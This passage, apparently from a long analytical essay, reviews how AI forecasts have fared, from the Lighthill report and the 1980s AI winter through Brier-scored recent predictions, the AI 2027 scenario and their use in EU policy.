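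According to Haigh, however, the council had commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. If so, the broken promises gave the council an argument for a decision it already wanted to make. Lighthill supported industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but objected to the ambition of joining them in a general science of machine intelligence.

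American AI laboratories also had trouble getting funding in the 1970s, more likely because of Congress than because of Lighthill, whom histories often blame. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about the military's power over universities, and by 1973 it had barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. That rule affected all basic research the agency supported, whether or not anyone had made rash promises about it.

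Haigh doubts that there was a general "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, in the 1970s. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while its parent society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. These figures measure interest, not funding, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories may have suffered. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, quoted by Muehlhauser, remembered 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", when the promise of applications kept up overall funding.

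### The Fifth Generation and the winter of the late 1980s

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, warned Americans that only massive public investment could stop Japan from overtaking them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He had helped invent expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists, and wanted the money spent on them. He also cofounded three companies. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, calls the campaign "hugely successful".

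The United States set up a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and in 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain's Alvey programme restored the funding cut after Lighthill's report. Japan's project ended in 1992, after the government had spent about $400 million. Its researchers built parallel computers that ran logic programs, but not the conversational machines they had planned, and American computing firms never faced the threat that Feigenbaum described. The American programmes had spent most of their money before anyone could know this.

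At a 1984 conference, the Yale professor and AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could "eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, within five years DARPA's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, start-ups would close and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and much of the rest of his scenario came true afterwards.

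DARPA had persuaded Congress to support Strategic Computing by promising military applications. It assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would work on a large scale once hardware improved. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed. The agency's leaders moved the money to high-performance numerical computing, partly because of these broken promises and partly because of federal budget cuts.

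The commercial collapse owed more to the products. The computer maker DEC reported that an expert system for configuring customers' orders, together with a related program, saved it over $40 million a year, but by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford a team that size, particularly when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Two firms founded by people from MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. The market for these machines collapsed from 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough that even customers who were still enthusiastic about AI had good reason to switch.

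Relational databases also began as a bold and disputed idea, and start-ups with university connections sold them too, but companies could use them without hiring a team of new specialists. Oracle, which sold one, became one of the world's most successful businesses. A technology can evidently survive early hype if customers find it useful.

The boom also had little to do with forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser cites a search that found only three such forecasts published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, none closely connected with expert systems. So the most severe winter followed exaggerated claims about products on sale and military systems a few years away. Using it as evidence of what happens when AGI forecasts fail requires assuming that investors would react the same way to a different kind of promise.

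### Always about twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 257 published predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions.

The mathematician I. J. Good is an extreme example of a forecaster who repeatedly placed advances in machine intelligence about two decades away. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an explosion in machine intelligence in 1978, 16 years later, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, 24 years later. A date about 20 years off is soon enough to interest people, but few will come back to check a forecast after that long.

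The sample limits what this pattern can show about AI forecasts in general. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, assembled the collection largely from predictions that were easy to find. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a later version and found that 46 came from three groups: early AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Machine-learning researchers might have given quite different dates. People who thought human-level AI was centuries away also had less reason to publish a date.

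The fact that forecasts often put AGI a similar number of years ahead does not prove them wrong. Forecasts made in 2012 that put it 15 to 25 years ahead refer to 2027 to 2037, and may still turn out to be right.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

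By 2021 software could match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as finding particular abnormalities on a scan, but no system could do a radiologist's whole job, which also includes choosing which scans to order, performing procedures and talking to patients and other doctors. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

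This forecast came with advice that students could act on, and two surveys measured how AI affected medical students' interest in radiology. Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students for a 2019 paper. About 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, and 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. One in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 students at 19 British medical schools for a 2020 paper, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

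Both surveys measured what students said, not what they later chose, and students with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. The researchers also asked about AI in general, so they could not separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of everything else the students had read. American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, so any lasting effect on training there was too small to stop its growth. If the forecast did drive good candidates away, it did so while hospitals were short of radiologists.

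### The forecasts that nobody remembers

Famous misses are a poor sample of past forecasts. Writers looking for an example of overconfidence easily find Simon, but few quote J. C. R. Licklider. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. He added that, once people and computers had learned to work closely together, the wait for machines to do such thinking alone might be 10 years or 500. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how fast the field would move towards human-level AI.

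The mistakes of critics who underestimated the technology also go unnoticed. In her widely used 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, on the grounds that none had succeeded. Large neural networks now start training from random values. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews describes making a similar mistake in the 2010s by thinking that acquaintances staking their careers on AI were making a bad bet. One of them, Chris Olah, went on to cofound Anthropic.

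A fair count of overstated forecasts would need every forecast made in a period, including the unremarkable ones, and a way to score them. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* identifies this as one of the main obstacles to assessing forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

Case histories can show how people used a forecast at the time. Lighthill's review shows that a funder's adviser read optimistic predictions and criticized the field for not meeting them, and Feigenbaum's campaign shows that a warning about a rival can help to raise public money. But case histories cannot show how large a forecast's effect was. For example, ARPA might have given Carnegie Mellon just as much money if Simon had predicted that a computer would become chess champion in forty years.

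## How recent forecasts have scored

Many recent AI forecasts are precise enough to score, because the forecasters gave a probability, a test result or a sum of money. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), and one who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.04.

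| Stated chance | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Someone who knows nothing can answer 50% every time and score 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by doing the same. Because the difference is squared, forecasters can also expect their best score when they give the probability they actually believe. On events that have a 20% chance, forecasters who say 20% will average 0.16, those who say 90% will average 0.65, and those who say 0% will average 0.20.

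A single result can't show who is the better forecaster. One time in five, a forecaster who gives 90% to an event with a 20% chance will outscore one who correctly gives it 20%. Even a whole season of questions may not be enough. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question on the platform's scale. But the scores varied so much from question to question that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

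Another problem with AI forecasts is that their outcomes are correlated. A forecaster who underestimates how fast models improve will probably guess too low on mathematics, coding and company revenue, so one mistake may cause ten misses.

Forecasters can make their calibration easier to check by choosing events of different difficulty. For each of five categories, including video, game design and mathematics, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists an easier and a harder task. It gives AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. If AI does all ten, the forecasts were probably too cautious.

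### Bold claims that missed

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that no such system had appeared by the end of 2025. Marcus had offered to bet Musk $1 million against the forecast. An investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, according to Marcus's post at the time, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not respond to Marcus's offer.

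Musk's forecast can't have an exact Brier score, because he said "probably" instead of giving a number. His score would be 0.36 if he meant 60% and 0.81 if he meant 90%.

He was less cautious the following year. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". Another forecaster in the collection saw "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of the next year. That is a forecast of 100%, which scores 1, the worst possible result, if the event doesn't happen.

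On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would surpass people at "anything digital" by the end of 2027, excluding only work that involves "shaping atoms". *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported that within weeks he was predicting AI would outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028.

Marcus thinks Musk simply postponed the old date by two years. But the August forecast is easier to check than the 2024 one, which predicted AI "smarter than any one human", because that phrase has no agreed test. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) notes that the August forecast is limited to digital work. Since it covers every digital task, a single one that people still do better in January 2028 would refute it.

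In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Six months later people were still writing far more than a tenth of the world's code. Amodei had not said whose code he meant, and programmers at an AI company use AI tools much more than programmers at a bank or a hospital. He could have avoided the dispute over whether his forecast came true by naming a group of programmers and a way of counting their code.

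Sam Altman's forecast for 2025 was more hedged. He wrote that January that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Companies did start using them in 2025, mainly for programming, but companies' output in general did not clearly change. A statement that something "may" happen can't be proved wrong when it doesn't happen, since Altman could have thought it had only a 30% chance. The forecast still misled readers who planned for agents to transform their companies that year.

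The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks the forecasts by Musk, Amodei and Altman as missed. As of September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven forecasts, and only one of the five had come true. That forecast, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had backed in a bet against Paul Christiano, was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

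One in five is a poor record, but it can't represent AI forecasts in general because the site selects "the loudest public predictions about AI". The score also depends on the test the grader chooses. The fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, which the site grades by whether demand for them fell. But Hinton was predicting how well the software would perform, and hospitals could have kept hiring radiologists even if he had been right.

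Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, another bold forecast that can soon be scored. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, using its own more exact definition. The author, who works on AI safety, gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wanted it to be more precise and to include intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. The 6% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time and 0.88 if it does (lower is better).

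### Forecasts that were too slow

People who gave careful numerical forecasts in 2024 and 2025 mostly made the opposite mistake. The largest record of such forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each month, the institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments).

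An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The research organisation METR estimates time horizons from software tasks. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast for December was therefore already too low and the other two were nearly met, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

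In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, found similar errors on other questions. He published his own forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. His forecasts for both were higher than most of the panel's.

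| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

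Todd had not expected a FrontierMath score above 90% until 2030. The errors on revenue and work tasks were much smaller.

Some panellists have since raised their estimates of AI's effect on society. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large that effect would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise from 7.86 to 8.06.

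They still forecast late dates for AGI. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that can outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both years assume that the panel will agree on AGI this century. Without that assumption the dates would be later, since the median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would not agree. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%, and would put the year with an even chance between 2050 and 2065.

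The institute's question wording has also drawn criticism. In its first survey, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, with AI able to do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable answer, and the high starting point may have raised everyone's estimates. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covered slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

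The post also pointed out that the institute had reported a 23% chance of rapid progress when the average expert had expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A forecaster who is certain of that share and one who only thinks it likely would give the same answer, so the figure is not a probability. The institute corrected its wording. The criticism doesn't affect the questions about time horizons or FrontierMath, where the experts predict a number that somebody will measure.

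Other forecasters did better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which participants predicted test scores for the end of that year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* described the same survey's forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The participants had volunteered for a survey about AI progress, so they may have followed the field more closely than most superforecasters.

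Forecasters who follow AI full-time were also surprised in 2026. On January 14, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, this time at a 50% success rate, with a likely range of about 15 to 40 hours. By early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered the forecast much too conservative. But METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, and the uncertainty range on its estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide for the measurement alone to show whether the forecast was too low.

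The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one with a computer-checked proof in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

A researcher whose median was 2054 might still have given 2026 a chance of a few per cent, but would score badly even so. Todd himself had given the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, came much closer. In July 2025 he thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so Marcus was right about Musk's 2025 deadline but wrong about Schmidt's forecast.

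Earlier forecasts by AI researchers had been more accurate. Six years after the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's 32 milestones with what had happened and concluded that the experts had been "just right". Researchers can evidently forecast well for several years and then miss a sudden acceleration.

### Todd's comparison and its limits

Todd used these results to rank groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. He thought the heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company heads promised something within six months, people would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

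Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. The article described what AI would be able to do at the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. He now judges about three of those descriptions to be on track and three or four too slow. Of his five formal forecasts for the panel, he counts three as within his range and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as much too slow.

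Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged how test scores rise. Under steady exponential growth, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% in one period doubles from 10% to 20% in a later one, so a test can look nearly impossible for a long time before scores rise quickly. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

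Todd's ranking is less reliable than the individual results. He chose which questions to compare, graded his own answers and had argued publicly for short timelines, so he had a reason to want the cautious forecasters to be wrong. He also didn't calculate a common score for the groups. He compared the panel's numbers with measured results, but relied on a general impression of what company heads had said. Tripling the company heads' timelines is also generous, since it gives something promised in two years six years to come true.

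The timing of the comparison also favours Todd's conclusion. He was writing in October, and several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. Because the record score on a test can only rise, a forecast can be shown to be too low months before its deadline, but not too high until the deadline has passed. Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he admits it may prove too high.

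Even a neutral grader would have marked the mathematics forecasts as too low, because the actual score of 94% was so far above the forecast of 32%. It is uncertain whether the same groups are equally wrong about AGI, since a model can solve nearly every problem in a test and still be unable to do most jobs.

Todd and AI Forecast Ledger reach nearly opposite conclusions because they cover different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger collected bold predictions, which fail when progress is slower than promised. Todd mostly used numerical estimates from a panel whose typical member expected gradual change. Either one alone gives a misleading picture of how people had forecast AI.

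### The scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known recent attempt to describe the route to superintelligence in detail. A small team that included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published it in April 2025. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research during 2027, and superintelligence follows soon after.

The year in *AI 2027* was the one Kokotajlo thought most likely, though many readers took it to be the authors' central estimate. His median had already moved to 2028, as another co-author explained on publication day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had later medians, and the post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they thought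 there was about an 80% chance of slower progress.

That explanation was easy to miss because the year was in the title, and the authors were sometimes vague about it. In an August 2026 interview, Lifland said they had tried to describe what they thought was most likely on the important points, but that "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode for the dates (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)).

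Both men have changed their median dates for AGI several times and have published the history. The table shows some of those dates. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
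| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Their estimates had grown closer by the time they published the scenario, and both forecasters then moved their estimates later. Lifland added two years to his in July 2025, partly because the team had corrected errors in its forecasting model.

When the team released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their predictions. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team, which works under that name, listed three kinds of error in the coverage:

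- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that an AI milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with a later date based on median estimates, which made the change look larger.
- The same four newspapers treated dates calculated from Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

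Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a shift of two to three years, so the newspapers were right that his estimate had become later. The team accepted part of the blame for the confusion between modes and medians, because it had not prominently reported its new mode or its old medians.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, AI 2027, by comparing the pace of actual events with the pace it predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) first estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70 to 90%.

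The story starts in April 2025 and reaches an "automated coder" 21 months later, at the start of 2027. The team now defines this as AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 21 months would take 28, so the automated coder would arrive in about August 2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

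The pace varied widely between predictions. Revenue grew faster than in the story, which had the largest AI company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was then earning at a rate of around $65 billion. The story correctly predicted that programming would be automated in early 2026 and that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones.

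AI Futures Project also reports several misses. China has apparently not merged its AI companies into one national effort, as it does in the story in mid-2026. The leading companies are less secure against theft and attack than the story's OpenBrain. AI speeds up software research less than the forecasters expected, and they now think this is partly because they overestimated the speed-up it was already giving in early 2025. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no rise, though they suspect it was a poor measure.

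The forecasters graded their own scenario, and the result depends on which measures they included and how they combined them. Extrapolating from the pace also assumes that it will stay constant. Still, few other forecasters have published so many dated predictions or later listed their own errors.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was November 2027, with an 80% range of January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070. The team has clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so readers know in advance why the forecasts will be hard to score if a government slows development and the dates pass.

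### A survey about methods

People who doubt short timelines often cite a survey in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question was about a method, not a date. A researcher who expected a better machine-learning method by 2028 and AGI a year later could have given the same answer as one who thought AGI was a century away. The result therefore can't be compared with a forecast such as "a 50% chance by 2040", given a Brier score, or checked at a deadline.

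It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Todd attributes recent progress to four methods: training models on more data with more computing power, training them further by rewarding correct answers, letting them reason for longer before answering, and building software that lets them use tools and work through long tasks. All four existed in early 2025, but a respondent who heard "scaling up" may have thought only of the first. If AGI arrives by 2030 through a combination of these methods and one new idea, most respondents could say they had been right.

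Doubts about whether current methods can lead to AGI are a reason to expect it later, because inventing a new method usually takes longer than scaling up one that works. But a forecaster can have these doubts and still expect AGI soon. When Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast forward in November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, although he thinks current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

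### Jobs and growth

Forecasts that the economy would change little at first were more accurate. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he says there were none. He had predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as normal "for a while". Marcus, who disagrees with Todd about much else, wrote in September 2026 that AI had barely affected the global economy. He pointed to the San Francisco Federal Reserve's latest estimates of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by added workers and equipment. A Bloomberg report he cited described the figures as poor and worse than those of the dot-com years.

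The rapid growth in AI revenue is consistent with this. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in July 2026 was $100 billion, about 0.1% of world output. The two companies can double their sales without visibly affecting GDP, and some of the money replaces what customers used to spend on other software.

AI use at work grew slightly faster than most forecasters expected, but from a low level. At the end of 2025, AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks, so even a 20% time saving on each would free only about 1% of all working time. That could affect growth or jobs only if companies used the time to produce more or cut staff.

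Altman's forecast about agents failed in a period when most forecasts of test scores were too low. This is partly because developers can raise a model's score on a programming test in a few months, whereas agents can't change what companies produce until managers trust them, reorganise work around them and decide who is responsible for their mistakes.

Forecasts of little economic change were also easier to get right. GDP and employment usually change slowly, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted that late 2026 would look much like early 2025. The success of these forecasts over 18 months is weak evidence about 2030, particularly if the forecasters also expected AI to be much worse at mathematics and programming than it now is.

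## How forecasts have reached government decisions

Governments had to make decisions about AI before anyone could check the accuracy of most of these forecasts. Showing that a forecast changed one of those decisions requires evidence that an official relied on it when making the decision and would probably have decided differently without it.

Documents that officials wrote before a decision can show that they relied on a forecast. Dates can rule out some claims of influence, since a speech in May can't have caused a plan published in April. It is much harder to know what officials would have done without the forecast, because they usually give several reasons for a decision and don't record how much each one counted. One rough check is to ignore the forecast and ask whether the remaining reasons would have been enough. Another is to look for something an existing AI system had recently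 done that could have persuaded the officials just as well.

### A sentence in a budget speech

The best-documented case began on May 20, 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke at a conference on the EU's budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

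Von der Leyen gave no source for either date in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), and didn't say who "we" were. The word "approach" is too vague to check. She spoke only of reasoning and never mentioned AGI or superintelligence, although Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described the sentence as being about superintelligence.

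Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and it had committed 90% of the current budget from the start, based on plans from 2019 and 2020. Less than 4% was flexible. She reasoned that nobody can know so far ahead what the EU will need to pay for, and gave AI and natural disasters as examples. Earlier in the speech she had recalled the pandemic, floods in Italy, an earthquake in Croatia and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

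In July 2025, after the AI forecast, the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. According to Euronews' *Von der Leyen launches hugely increased €2 trillion EU budget* (2025), the flexibility was meant to help the EU cope with unforeseen crises. Even without the forecast, the Commission would almost certainly have asked for a more flexible budget because of a pandemic, a war and several natural disasters.

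### The sources behind the sentence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the claim and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It named four people: Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

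On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists from Europe and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures. The blogger peberanek reproduced its opening paragraphs in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). The scientists called the claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and described its sources as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also argued that repeating such statements damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge and fed a speculative bubble.

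Besides a retraction, the signatories asked the Commission to assess companies' claims about AI rigorously and to make sure it had independent scientific advice, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. They were concerned that the Commission both regulates AI companies and buys from them, so its staff need to be able to judge what those companies say.

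In the passage about the Commission's sources, the scientists named Amodei, Huang and Altman but not Bengio. The omission matters because the other three run companies that profit from high expectations of AI, while Bengio is an academic. If L'Indipendente is right to include him in its list, the Commission did not rely only on people with a commercial interest in AI. But his inclusion doesn't show that he expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, and the Commission would have needed a specific forecast from him to support its date.

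The disclosure is also limited evidence that the Commission relied on the sources it listed. The ICCL found that at least one link in the Commission's answer had come from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission replied that its staff use AI in their daily work but "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. If an official used ChatGPT to find support for the sentence after the ICCL's request arrived, the listed sources may not be the ones the speechwriter had read in May.

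In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only "saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." This fairly described von der Leyen's argument about the budget, but it is hard to reconcile with her statement that "we expect this to happen already next year", even allowing for the difference between approaching human reasoning and reaching it. The Commission could have avoided the dispute by saying in May that some developers expected human-level reasoning within a few years and that the budget should allow for that possibility.

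### The AI Continent plan

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, signed the letter. A week later, in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they went further and accused the Commission of building the same speculation into its policies. Their main evidence was the Commission's plan to expand the EU's AI industry.

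The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* on April 9, 2025, six weeks before the speech. In it, the Commission said it expected the next generation of leading models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", but gave no year. The forecast was part of the case for "AI gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each. The largest machines in the EU's existing network of publicly funded AI centres had up to 25,000. The Commission wanted to raise €20 billion from public and private sources for up to five gigafactories.

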